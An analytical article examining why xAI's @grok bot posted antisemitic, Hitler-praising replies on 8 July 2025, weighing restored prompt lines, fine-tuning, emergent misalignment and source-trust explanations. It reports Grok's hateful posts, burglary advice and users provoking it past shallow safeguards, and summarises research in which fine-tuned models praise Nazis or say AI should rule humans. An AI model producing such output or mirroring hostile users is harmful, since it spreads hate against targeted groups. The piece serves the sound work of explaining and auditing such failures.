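xAI also does not say whether the 7 July update went through its usual testing. The company wrote that it follows "standard procedures" before releasing changes to @grok. It first evaluates a new language model alone, then connects it to the @grok software and tests the whole system, partly by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model had not changed. Neither would reading the intended system prompt, because the software added the old lines by itself. Only a test of the complete system with the update installed could have caught the problem, and either xAI did not run one or the test missed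 it.

Members of Congress questioned Musk about this in the U.S. Senate letter of 21 July. They asked what tests xAI runs before it updates Grok, whether it had followed a different process this time, whether there had been any warning signs before the release, and which of the checks promised in May it had introduced. They dated the update to 4 July, the day of Musk's announcement, so their questions do not mention the change that xAI had blamed. Fortune (2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had released Grok 4 and its predecessors without disclosing any safety testing.

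xAI also did not explain its delay in turning the bot off. It says it began investigating on the morning of 8 July, as soon as it noticed the replies, but it did not turn the bot off until mid-afternoon. So @grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff knew something was wrong. Staff may have spent part of that time working out how serious the problem was. But xAI had promised in May to have a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock, and it did not explain what that team was doing.

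In the thread, xAI did not mention the instructions it had published on 6 July. Willison noticed that the company was blaming "a different set of prompts" from the one most people had suspected.

### Musk on "garbage" in the model

Musk also posted about the problem on 12 July, in a different tone. He wrote that it was "surprisingly hard" to avoid both "mechahitler" and its left-wing opposite, which he described with a string of insults. Maginative quotes the next part of the post, in which Musk said he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", without success, because "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He added that the next foundation model, version 7, should be much better.

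A foundation model is the large, general-purpose language model that a company builds its products on, and the garbage is presumably poor material in its training data. Musk was therefore blaming the part of Grok that xAI had just said was not at fault. The two statements are compatible if Musk meant Grok's political leanings in general rather than the events of 8 July. They can also both be right about 8 July if the old instructions brought out something the model had already learned. In that case, the cause was "independent" of the language model only in the sense that xAI had not changed the model that night.

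## How could a few lines of instructions lead to praise of Hitler?

None of the old instructions that xAI blamed mentions Jews or Hitler. If the company's account is right, Grok's language model could already imitate antisemitic writing, users on X supplied the hostile threads, and the instructions made the model more likely to respond with similar posts.

Most of Grok's training text comes from the public internet, which contains a great deal of abuse. Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, says in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a model trained on such material can "mimic the style and substance of the worst offenders on the internet". AI companies train their models further so that they normally answer like a polite assistant. This makes hateful text unlikely but doesn't erase what the model learned about how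 to write it, which is why Grok could use "every damn time" the way antisemites do.

Before writing each word, the model calculates a probability for every word that could come next. This probability is P(w | s, t, q), where w is the word, s is the system prompt, t is the thread and q is the user's request. It also depends on the part of the reply already written. Because the probability depends on s as well as on the model's weights, an update that changes only s can produce very different posts.

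On the internet, a thread sneering at Jewish surnames usually continues with another sneer, whereas a polite assistant would most likely give a factual answer or refuse. Grok could produce either kind of reply, and its system prompt changes how likely each one is.

### What each line could do

The instruction to reflect the tone of a post is sensible when someone asks a casual question, because they probably want a casual answer. But it did not tell the model to copy a post's tone without its opinions, and in a hostile thread the two are hard to separate. A reply can't easily sound contemptuous without showing contempt for somebody, and the people posting in the thread have already chosen a target.

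The line about replying like a human and being engaging discourages refusals. People arguing on X rarely write that they can't help with a request, and refusals are among the least engaging replies. The same line also barred repeating what the post already contained, so Grok had to add something. This may be why Grok commented on Steinberg's surname when the user had only asked who the woman was.

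Grok's training would normally make it less likely to write things that offend people. The remaining line told it not to worry about offending the "politically correct", and people often use that term for anyone who objects to racist remarks. A model that follows this line could ignore such objections.

Only one of the three lines, the one on tone, makes the bot's attitude depend on the thread. In a thread about tomatoes, the three lines together should produce chatty advice. That fits the rough estimate that @grok was still giving mostly ordinary answers on 8 July.

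### An invented example

Suppose a newspaper posts that a town is closing its library, and a user asks, "@grok who is behind this?" The earlier replies discuss the town's budget in a neutral thread, but blame and jeer at immigrants in a hostile one.

Without the tone line, Grok says in both threads that the council voted to close the library to save money. In the hostile thread, it may add that immigrants had nothing to do with the decision. With the tone line, Grok's answer in the neutral thread becomes a little chattier. In the hostile thread, Grok is supposed to sound like the people jeering. It could do that by being rude about the council, but it is more likely to jeer at immigrants because the thread is already full of jeers at them.

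The table gives made-up numbers of hateful replies per 1,000 answers.

| | Neutral thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tone line | 0 | 2 |
| With the tone line | 0 | 100 |

A tester who tried the tone line only on neutral threads would conclude that it was safe. Later in 2025, Mei and colleagues measured an average of 13,000 replies an hour. At that rate, if 1% of requests came from hostile threads, the bot would post about 13 hateful replies an hour with the line, compared with about one every four hours without it. That would add up to roughly 200 hateful replies in the 16 hours that xAI's update was live, but 999 in every 1,000 replies would still be harmless.

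### How one reply shapes the next

Grok's replies become part of the thread. When the next person tags the bot, the model reads its own earlier replies along with everyone else's posts, and an instruction to reflect the tone applies to those replies too. At the time, thezvi suggested this mechanism, in which a model that has produced some ugly output goes on to predict what the source of such output would write next, "and that gets super ugly".

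The thread about Hollywood developed this way, with each question accepting Grok's previous answer and asking it to go one step further. The reply naming Hitler also ended with "every damn time", the phrase Grok had used about Steinberg. The user had asked the question under Torba's post celebrating Grok's behaviour, so the earlier remark was probably in the context.

The thread is only one influence, though. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a way to measure, from a model's internal activity, how close the model is to its usual assistant persona at each turn of a conversation. That closeness depended most on the user's latest message and less on how close the model had been the turn before. If Grok works similarly, a hostile thread would not have kept it hostile unless users kept pushing. This would help explain why Grok sometimes admitted that it had misidentified the woman and then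 went back to antisemitic remarks in the same conversation.

xAI evidently thought that copying from the context was a problem. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), the prompt for X's "Ask Grok" function that week included the line "You never parrot the crap from context."

### How to find out which line did it

Removing one line at a time, the simplest form of ablation, can mislead if the lines interact. If Grok posts something hateful only when all three lines are present, removing any one of them stops the posts, so each looks like the whole cause. If the tone line and the engagement line are each enough to cause such posts, removing only one changes nothing, and a tester would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

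xAI would have to test all eight combinations of the three lines to tell these cases apart. Let r(T, E, O) be the share of hateful replies, where T, E and O are each 1 if the tone, engagement or offence line, respectively, is present and 0 if it is absent. The effect of the tone line alone is r(1,0,0) − r(0,0,0). Its effect when the other two are present is r(1,1,1) − r(0,1,1). If the second number is much larger, the tone line does most of its harm in combination with the other lines.

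The update restored eleven lines, each of which could be kept or removed. That gives 2,048 possible combinations, so xAI presumably tested only some of them. It would also have needed to run each one many times, because the model's answers vary. If a tester sees no hateful replies in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a repaired bot gives hateful replies less than once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 3,000 replies with none hateful, on threads like those that caused the trouble.

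For outsiders to judge the result, xAI would have had to publish the test threads and how it chose them, the rest of the system prompt, and the number of runs for each combination. It would also have had to report the share of hateful replies for each combination, including a baseline with none of the old lines, and explain who or what decided that a reply was hateful. It would have had to count refusals separately, because a line that turns refusals into harmless answers has a different effect from one that turns them into abuse.

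Academics routinely publish this sort of information. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested how six AI systems answer political questions from users with different views. Timoneda registered the study's design before collecting data, ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and type of user, included a baseline in which the system had no information about the user, and counted refusals as results. Two language models graded every answer and agreed 93.9% of the time, and a person graded 700 answers as a check.

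Nobody outside xAI could now repeat its test exactly, even with full figures from the company. Timoneda notes that Grok 3 is no longer available to query. Grok 3 was presumably the model behind @grok on 8 July 2025, since Musk did not present Grok 4 until the following night.

### Tone mirroring in Grok's public replies

The most direct public evidence that Grok mirrors its users comes from @GrokSet, a collection of 1,098,394 posts from public threads between March and October 2025. Migliarini and colleagues divided each day into six-hour blocks and searched each block for replies by @grok, usually taking up to 300 conversations. They then traced each reply back up its thread to find the posts it was answering, recovering every post in about 90% of the threads.

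They then ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity, and three people read everything it flagged. It flagged only 366 replies, or 0.09% of the total, with 150 classed as obscene, 63 as insults, 36 as sexually explicit and 117 under a general "toxicity" category. It flagged none as threats or as "identity attacks", the category for abuse aimed at groups such as Jews.

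Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok rarely produced the flagged replies unprompted. In some cases, the user had asked it to play a character, and Grok did so at the expense of its usual restraint. In others, the user had been vulgar or aggressive, and Grok answered in the same style. The researchers call Grok's safeguards "shallow" because users needed no technical skill to get past them.

The second pattern is the tone mirroring that xAI described in its apology, but the published examples are much milder than the posts of 8 July. In one, a user swears at Grok, and it replies with a correct but equally profane explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Grok copied the vulgarity without adopting a hateful opinion. In another thread, a user's question took "Jewish subversion" for granted, and Grok rejected that premise. Most of the sample comes from months when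 the old instructions were not in force. This suggests that Grok already had some tendency to mirror its users, which the instructions could have strengthened.

The study gives no toxicity figures by month, so it doesn't show whether July stood out, as one would expect. It also missed the worst replies, since it counted no identity attacks in a period that includes 8 July. xAI's deletions probably explain much of this. The researchers collected threads by searching for Grok replies, so a reply that xAI had already deleted could not start a thread. They acknowledge that moderation may have removed the worst failures before they collected their data, and call their toxicity rate a conservative lower bound.

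They had also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations per block, while they adjusted their software. At that rate, they would have collected about 400 conversations, with perhaps 900 replies by Grok, from the 16 hours when the update was live. In the worst hour, by the earlier rough estimate, one reply in 130 contained "every damn time". Even if that rate had held for all 16 hours, the sample would have included only about seven such replies before any deletions.

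Detoxify may have missed some of the replies that survived. The remark about Steinberg's surname contains no slur, and a reply counted as an identity attack only if Detoxify scored it above 0.9 out of 1. Polish, the language in which Grok insulted Donald Tusk, is not among the seven languages the researchers list for their versions of Detoxify.

The other two large samples of @grok's replies do not cover 8 July, because Bobek and colleagues stopped collecting in May and Mei and colleagues started in August. The study of @GrokSet is therefore decent evidence that Grok ordinarily mirrors its users' tone, but it is almost no help in explaining what happened on 8 July.

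### Can a hostile context do this on its own?

Experiments with other models help separate the effect of a hostile context from the effect of an instruction to imitate it. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to Grok's situation. In it, six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek replied to real posts on X about the 2024 US election, each time in the role of one of 1,186 real users. The model received either only an estimate of that user's political leaning or the user's profile and 30 of their past posts.

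The models wrote few toxic replies when given only the political leaning. They wrote more when given the 30 posts, and Google's models exceeded the human users' rate of about 5%. Most models also tended to write replies more toxic than the typical post among the 30. If Grok exaggerated in the same way, an instruction to reflect the tone of a thread could have produced something worse than the thread. But Nudo and colleagues told their models to impersonate a particular person, which is a stronger instruction than xAI's, and they did not test Grok.

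Hostile text seems to affect a model less when the model has not been told to imitate it, though the evidence is mixed. *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), which used language models to simulate online arguments, reports that models with safety training do not naturally answer toxic posts with toxic posts. The researchers had to tell the simulated participants to react.

Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) got a different result in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, where they fed ChatGPT real quarrels one turn at a time. As the quarrels went on, ChatGPT returned the insults and eventually threatened to scratch the other person's car. According to Euronews, OpenAI responded that the model was GPT-4o, an old one it no longer offers. So a long quarrel can make at least some models abusive, but returning an opponent's insults is very different from recommending Hitler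 to a bystander.

Timoneda tested attitudes to Nazism directly. A scripted user expressed sympathy for the Nazi period over several messages, asked the system for its verdict, and then pressed it twice for a direct answer. All six systems, including Grok 4.3, condemned Nazism throughout, and Grok averaged 10 on a scale where 10 meant unambiguous condemnation.

The same version of Grok adapted its answers to the user much more on climate change. On a scale whose top score, 10, matched the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 9.64 when it knew nothing about the user and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. In about a quarter of its answers to sceptics, it sided with them outright. On whether pineapple belongs on pizza, it followed the user's opinion more closely than any of the other systems.

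Grok 4.3 therefore adapts quite readily to its users, but a sympathetic user alone did not get it to defend Nazism. This fits xAI's claim that the old instructions were essential, but the support is indirect because Timoneda ran the test in July 2026, in private conversations with one user, on a model a year newer than the one behind the MechaHitler posts. xAI may also have trained the newer model to be firmer on this subject.

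### Small changes in wording

Other experiments used context that was not abusive. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to read or discuss, and asked again. After Grok 4 read political texts from the opposing side, up to 80,000 words long, its stated positions shifted by 27.2%, the most of the six models tested. The others shifted by 6.7% to 18.4%. When Grok 4 searched for its own material instead, the shift was 10.8%. In a separate test on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of debate with another model.

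A thread on X is far shorter than a political book, so these figures can't show how much Grok would shift in a few posts. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested much smaller changes. It asked ten models about contentious political topics, using pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

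Putting a political assumption into the question had a larger effect than changing a term. On a five-point scale, the average difference between opposing versions was 1.14 points for assumptions and 0.74 for terms. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that some of this effect is agreement with whatever the question assumes. Grok showed the same kind of agreement in the Hollywood thread, where it accepted the user's assumption that some group was behind the films' "subversive themes".

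A prompt can also point towards Nazism without mentioning it. In *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming*, Abram (2026) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The prompt first showed five examples of an unrelated task, thinking of a number. When most of the numbers were neo-Nazi codes, such as 88, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose more guests who were authoritarian or otherwise sinister, and in a few of the 100 runs it listed only Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted in the same direction by a quarter to a half as much, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did not shift.

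The threads of 8 July were full of such codes, so this effect may have contributed to what Grok wrote. Abram suggests that larger models are more susceptible because they have learned more of the associations, though three models from one company are weak evidence. Even harmless numbers shifted Sonnet's choices somewhat, and nonsense words led it to write more nonsense in about 40% of runs. An ablation should therefore also replace a suspect line with an irrelevant one, to check whether any change to the prompt alters the result.

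The effect of a line also depends on the model it is given to. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports tests on versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave. With no system prompt, these models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of cases. A line telling them to be funny when roleplaying raised this to 69%, while a line telling them to adopt an unexpected character reduced it to zero. Neither line mentions Hitler, and neither seems likely to have such an effect on an ordinary model. xAI's three lines may likewise have had the effect the company described only because of something particular to Grok's training.

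## Is xAI's explanation complete?

xAI's account fits most of what @grok posted on 8 July, but it can't explain the antisemitic replies of the previous weekend, because Grok wrote them before the update that the company blamed. It also leaves open whether the restored instructions were enough by themselves, or had this effect only because of something else xAI had recently changed.

### The weekend before the update

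The replies about Hollywood came at least 27 hours too early to be caused by the update late on Monday. xAI's best answer is that its thread claimed to cover only 8 July. The posts do differ in style. Over the weekend, Grok attributed its claims to "critics" and "theories". By Tuesday it was joking about Hitler's moustache and using neo-Nazi catchphrases. The update is a natural explanation for that change, especially since it told Grok to write like a human and not to worry about giving offence.

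But if this answer is right, something had already gone wrong. In June, according to eWeek, Grok had dismissed claims of "Jewish control" as antisemitic and had written that the religion of media executives is only one of several influences on what they produce. By 6 July it was naming Jewish executives as the group behind Hollywood's "subversive themes". xAI did not explain in its thread what changed between June and 6 July.

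Grok's prompt may already have included the new "politically incorrect" line when Grok wrote the Hollywood thread that weekend, possibly before xAI uploaded the line to GitHub. The line allowed politically incorrect claims if they were "well substantiated". In the thread, which thezvi reproduces, Grok wrote that its complaints were "substantiated by extensive critiques", and later that "Critics substantiate that this overrepresentation influences content". This is an odd use of the verb, since critics don't substantiate a claim merely by making it, but a model might produce it when trying to follow an instruction about substantiation. This is a guess from two sentences. Anyone with a collection of Grok's June replies could test it by checking how often Grok used the word then.

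According to Axios, Reichlin-Melnick, who found hundreds of replies containing "every damn time", said this was not new behaviour for the bot. If Grok used the phrase in this way before 11 pm on 7 July, the update can't have introduced it, although it may have made it much more common. But Axios gives no dates for the earlier posts, and Reichlin-Melnick blamed prompts that Musk had "put in a few days ago", so his remark doesn't show that the problem was old.

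### Posts that nobody asked for

xAI said the old instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech that users had already posted. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had sometimes been the first to bring up Jews. The Forward's *How Grok's Nazi escapade perfectly captured our antisemitic moment* similarly describes users who asked "banal questions" and got aggressive replies. The best example is the remark about the surname Steinberg, because the user had only asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot.

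xAI could reply that the thread a reader sees is only part of what Grok reads. Grok can't have learned the name "Cindy Steinberg" in connection with the Texas floods from its training, because the floods had happened only four days earlier. It can't have read the name off the woman's uniform either, since the name tag showed a different one. So the name must have reached the model through its context, most likely in posts from X that the software had retrieved. Many of the posts about Steinberg that week were furious, and some were antisemitic. Grok could therefore have been mirroring hostile posts that neither the user nor anyone reading the thread could see.

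This is a good reply, but it requires a broader claim than the one xAI mostly made. The company said the update had made @grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", which could include search results. But when it described the effects of the three lines, it referred to hate speech "in the same X thread" and to "prior posts in the thread".

Engadget noticed that Grok kept mentioning Steinberg in posts where nobody had asked about her. Another of the restored instructions may explain this. According to the copy of the apology in *Groks instructies*, a Dutch-language web page, the instruction was that Grok "must mention" any news, backstory or world event related to a post. This could lead a model that had just read about Steinberg to bring her up whenever a post seemed connected with the floods, left-wing activism or Jews. xAI did not list this line among the main causes. Perhaps removing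 it had little effect on how hateful the replies were, even if the line influenced their subject.

Users did provoke many of the other posts, and provocation alone can make a badly protected bot produce extremist statements. NPR recalls that users baited Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it within a day or so. But Tay was new, whereas people had been trying to bait @grok for four months. Messing, the New York University researcher, told Engadget that Musk "isn't necessarily wrong" about manipulation, because it is hard to train a model to withstand every trick, but that manipulation doesn't fully explain Grok's pro-Nazi posts.

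The unprompted posts therefore weaken any claim that Grok only copied the people who tagged it. They do much less to weaken the claim that the update caused the extremist posts, since the update could also have changed how Grok used the posts it retrieved.

### The instructions that were not on GitHub

After the apology, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, but didn't find it (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*). Babuschkin had earlier written, in a post since deleted, that the company left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see them. But in July, the repository didn't show them all the instructions. People who studied it on 8 July were discussing the "politically incorrect" line while @grok was also following eleven instructions they couldn't see.

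xAI has a fair defence here too. By its account, software added the old text unintentionally, and nobody uploads instructions they don't know are running. The absence of the line even fits the claim that the code was "deprecated". The repository goes back only to May, so instructions that xAI had retired before then would not appear in its history.

That defence raises a problem of timing, though. @grok began answering the public in March. If xAI retired the instructions between March and May, the bot probably used them in public for some weeks, and there are no reports that it praised Hitler during that time. If xAI retired them before March, it must have written them for a test version or some other reply feature. xAI could have cleared this up by saying when it introduced the instructions and when it retired them.

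At least one of the instructions seems to have been used in public without disaster. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that xAI's published prompt from two months earlier had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and the restored text contained much the same warning. xAI did not blame that line, as one would expect if it had done no comparable harm in May and June. Nobody can check the three lines xAI did blame in the same way without knowing when they were last in use.

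According to eWeek, xAI also updated Grok's system prompts several more times between Sunday and Tuesday. A repository that employees update by hand is least reliable when prompts change this quickly, because a lag of even a few hours then matters more.

Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would prevent delays and omissions, but it wouldn't necessarily have exposed the restored instructions. The "code path" that xAI blamed assembled the model's input, so an automatic copy of the stored prompt might have looked normal while the software was adding eleven lines to that input. To reveal those lines, xAI would have to publish the text as the model receives it, with users' posts and personal details removed.

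### Did Musk contradict xAI?

xAI had cleared the language model, yet on the same day Musk complained about "garbage" in it. If Musk was explaining the events of 8 July, either xAI's statement was incomplete or Musk's was wrong.

xAI's best reply is that Musk was talking about politics in general. Musk's next remarks support this. In a post of 13 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces, Musk wrote that "The right doesn't write very much!" and that there was "not much in the middle" either. This is a complaint that too much of Grok's training text comes from the left. It can hardly be an explanation of why Grok praised Hitler, and it says nothing about which software was running on 8 July.

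The language model may have contributed even though xAI had not changed it. The trigger is the change that made the behaviour start when it did, and the model's disposition is how readily it behaves that way when the context encourages it. A dry forest and a match both cause a fire, but only the match explains when it started. xAI's thread is about the trigger, while Musk's complaint, if it applies to 8 July at all, is about the disposition.

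xAI's ablations can't settle how much the disposition contributed. At most, they show that the lines were necessary for that model, in combination with the rest of that prompt. The same lines might have had a different effect on the model @grok was using in May. To find out, xAI would have to run the threads of 8 July through both models, with and without the restored lines. The results would look something like this:

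| What caused the posts | May model, with the lines | July model, without the lines | July model, with the lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lines alone | Many hateful replies | Few | Many |
| A change in the model alone | Few | Many | Many |
| Both together | Few | Few | Many |

xAI's description of its tests covers only the two right-hand columns. If its account of them is accurate, they rule out a change in the model alone. They can't distinguish between the lines alone and both together, because the two cases differ only in the left-hand column.

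The other cause may have been the system prompt rather than the model. By 7 July, the system prompt to which the software added the old lines was new and included the "politically incorrect" line. The old lines may have been tolerable with the March or May prompt and become dangerous only when combined with the July one. This is the simplest way to reconcile xAI's account with the absence of similar posts in the spring, and it would also explain why the trouble began at the weekend and then got much worse. xAI did not say whether it had tested the combination.

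### Was the published prompt enough?

Before the apology, most people who blamed the prompt meant the "politically incorrect" line. If that line was the cause, the trouble should have started around 6 July, and Grok should have presented its offensive claims as supported by evidence. The Hollywood replies fit both expectations. But the line doesn't explain why Grok's posts suddenly got worse on 8 July.

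thezvi, whose full name is Zvi Mowshowitz, doubted that the line could have done it alone. The blogger was "very confident" that adding it to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini "would not have caused anything like this". Messing agreed that a shift in training was a likelier cause than a prompt, and told Engadget that if one prompt had been all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, this would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". Messing would expect a company to prevent hateful answers through further training, or at least with a second model that detects them.

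Mark Riedl, a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, thought a prompt alone could have caused the posts. He told CNN that added words sometimes have very little effect and sometimes "push it over a tipping point", and that this line had given Grok's network access to "circuits that typically are not used". Experiments on other models support the general point, but Riedl could not inspect Grok's network, so his remark about circuits is best taken as a metaphor.

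These opinions conflict less than they seem to. thezvi compared Grok with other companies' models, which were trained differently, and a line that is harmless to Claude might not be harmless to Grok. thezvi and Messing were also judging the one line they could see, and didn't yet know about the instructions to reflect a post's tone and reply like a human, which are more obviously risky in a hostile thread. Their doubts are good evidence against the theory popular on 8 July, but weaker evidence against the explanation xAI published four days later.

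xAI kept a stricter version of the published line in the repaired bot's prompt, which is further evidence that the line was not enough on its own to cause the posts. This isn't a clean test, because the company had changed several other things as well, but it evidently did not consider the line dangerous enough to drop. Other evidence suggests that such wording mainly changes Grok's politics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes them as moving right after similar edits.

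### Trust in posts and web pages

Wyatt Walls, who tests language models as a hobby, pointed out that the 6 July edit to the published prompt also removed lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and web search results. thezvi thought that treating individual posts as trustworthy would be "rather deranged" and would explain some of what people saw.

Suppose a search returns ten posts that hint at a Jewish conspiracy. A cautious model would report that some users are making insinuations. A model that treats the posts as reliable, and has been told not to avoid offensive conclusions, may state the conspiracy as fact. thezvi describes this combination, in which Grok accepts what people imply and then states it explicitly.

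If this explanation is right, Grok's answers should vary with what its search finds, and they did. When Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be harmful, it relied on the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. That same week, it told other users that Trump's cuts had damaged the National Weather Service. A model with a fixed far-right bias would presumably have been more consistent.

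Grok 4, the next version, later showed that a model can repeat the name "MechaHitler" without a hostile user or the old instructions. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison reproduces, Grok 4 had no surname, so when users of the private app asked for one, it searched the internet, found the MechaHitler meme about itself and treated it as true. xAI's remedy included an instruction that Grok's answers must come from its own "independent analysis".

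Still, misplaced trust in sources explains false claims better than it explains tone. A model that trusts its sources too much might repeat the false claim that Jews control Hollywood, but that gives little reason to expect it to write "pass the mustache" when somebody objects. The restored instructions about humour, tone and offence explain that reply much better, while misplaced trust is a strong candidate for explaining the weekend's posts.

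### Fine-tuning towards Musk's views

thezvi's own "baseline presumption", before xAI gave its explanation, was that the company had fine-tuned Grok, with the changes to the prompt "helping things along". There was a plausible motive. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to retrain it on a rewritten version of human knowledge. Musk also asked X users for "divisive facts" that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", and according to Axios the suggestions included Holocaust denial. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, relays the speculation that xAI had trained Grok on such posts. No evidence has emerged that it did.

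There is firmer evidence that xAI tried to influence Grok's politics through training in general. According to a Business Insider investigation cited by CBS News, xAI told its "AI tutors", who help train Grok by assessing and writing answers, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The guidance also said that Grok shouldn't "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", which wouldn't encourage it to mirror a user's tone. Such guidance could have shaped Grok's disposition over months, but it can't explain why the worst posts appeared on one Tuesday.

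Arthur B., whom thezvi quotes, suspected that xAI had tried to extract an ideology from the posts of X users whom Musk followed. Read goes further and suggests that Grok was trying hard to be like Musk. Read argues that if training had taught Grok to identify with Musk, it might also have picked up what Read regards as Musk's antisemitism, without Musk's sense of where to stop. There is decent evidence that Grok identified with Musk to some extent. It had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk, and users soon found Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts before giving its own opinion. But a habit of consulting Musk would lead us to expect posts resembling Musk's, not praise of Hitler, since even in Read's view Musk stops short of saying that Hitler was right.

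The effects of fine-tuning should persist after a prompt edit, until the company replaces or retrains the model. The extremist posts of 8 July stopped when xAI disabled the bot, and the repaired bot was back within days. xAI could have restored older weights in that time, but it said the cause had nothing to do with the model.

An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that it is hard to prompt a model out of its ingrained worldview and taboos, and that a model pushed this way becomes "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". This fits the prompt explanation rather well, although others took it as support for fine-tuning. It describes @grok on 8 July, when it condemned Nazism in one reply and joked about Hitler in another. A model successfully trained to hold Nazi opinions would probably have been more consistent.

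### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also unintentionally make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported it in early 2025, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and builds on their experiment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned politics or ethics. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Some answers recommended dangerous acts, said that AI should rule over humans, or praised Nazi leaders.

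Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Models trained on the same insecure code did not change either if the user had asked for it for educational purposes. The cause was apparently that the training data implied an assistant that deceives the person it is helping. One interpretation is that the model learns that it is the kind of assistant that does harm, and then acts that way on other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen series.

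When Grok praised Hitler, people who knew this research noticed the resemblance. Arthur B. joked that xAI must have trained the new Grok on insecure code. A more serious version of the idea is that training Grok to be offensive about politics made it offensive in general. Grok also gave advice on breaking into Will Stancil's house, which fits this idea because burglary has little to do with political correctness.

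A generally misaligned model would be expected to misbehave on ordinary subjects too, for example by sometimes giving dangerous advice about medicines or money outside hostile threads. Reports from 8 July don't describe this. Grok's abuse mostly concerned the subjects its users were arguing about, and much of it came after repeated requests.

Later work makes the idea harder to dismiss. *Conditional misalignment* found that a single unrelated line in the system prompt could more than double the rate at which a fine-tuned model called itself Hitler, or reduce it to zero. A model may therefore acquire such a problem in training but show it only under certain instructions. If Grok was such a model, xAI's ablations would have pointed to three lines of the prompt even though the problem was in the weights. This possibility fits nearly all the evidence, but that is also a weakness, because little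 could count against it without access to Grok's training. No evidence shows that xAI trained Grok on anything like the insecure code.

### Was @grok already running Grok 4?

Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested that the antisemitic posts came from a "soft launch" of Grok 4, meaning xAI had put the new model into use before announcing it. If so, Ringer said in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, a proper fix would probably require retraining, and xAI could only apply "Band-Aids", such as filters and prompt changes, before the official launch that night.

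According to Read, Walls had the same suspicion, based on the answer about Epstein. Grok 4 turned out to look up Musk's opinions when someone asked for its own, so a bot that answered as Musk several days before the launch might have been Grok 4. A simpler explanation is that the search may have returned Musk's public statements about meeting Epstein, and the bot kept his "I" when summarizing them, a mistake any model could make.

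If the theory is right, Grok 4 should have been unusually easy to provoke into Nazi remarks in the private app, which outsiders could check after 9 July. Plenty of people were looking for faults that week, and by Thursday night they had discovered that the model searched for Musk's views. They do not seem to have found anything like the posts of 8 July, apart from the surname that Grok 4 had picked up from the web. The new model alone was evidently not enough to produce such posts, but it might still have been more sensitive than Grok 3 to the restored instructions, which the app did not use.

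Ringer was speaking before xAI gave its explanation, when a soft launch was a sensible guess. That guess can now be right only if xAI's statement about the model is false or seriously misleading. PolitiFact says Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, the day after the outburst, but that is the date of the official launch and doesn't rule out an earlier trial.

### What the private app rules out

The private Grok app apparently behaved normally while @grok was praising Hitler. How much this proves depends on whether both used the same weights, which xAI has not stated directly.

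| Explanation | What to expect in the private app on 8 July | How strongly its normal behaviour counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restored instructions in @grok's software | No change | Not at all |
| The "politically incorrect" line | A change only if the app's prompt also had the line | Weakly |
| Too much trust in X posts and web pages | Occasional bad answers, depending on the search | Weakly |
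| Fine-tuning or emergent misalignment in a model both services used | Some hateful answers | Strongly if no special prompt was needed, otherwise weakly |
| The same fault in a model only @grok used | No change | Not at all |
| A soft launch of Grok 4 on X alone | No change before 9 July | Not at all |

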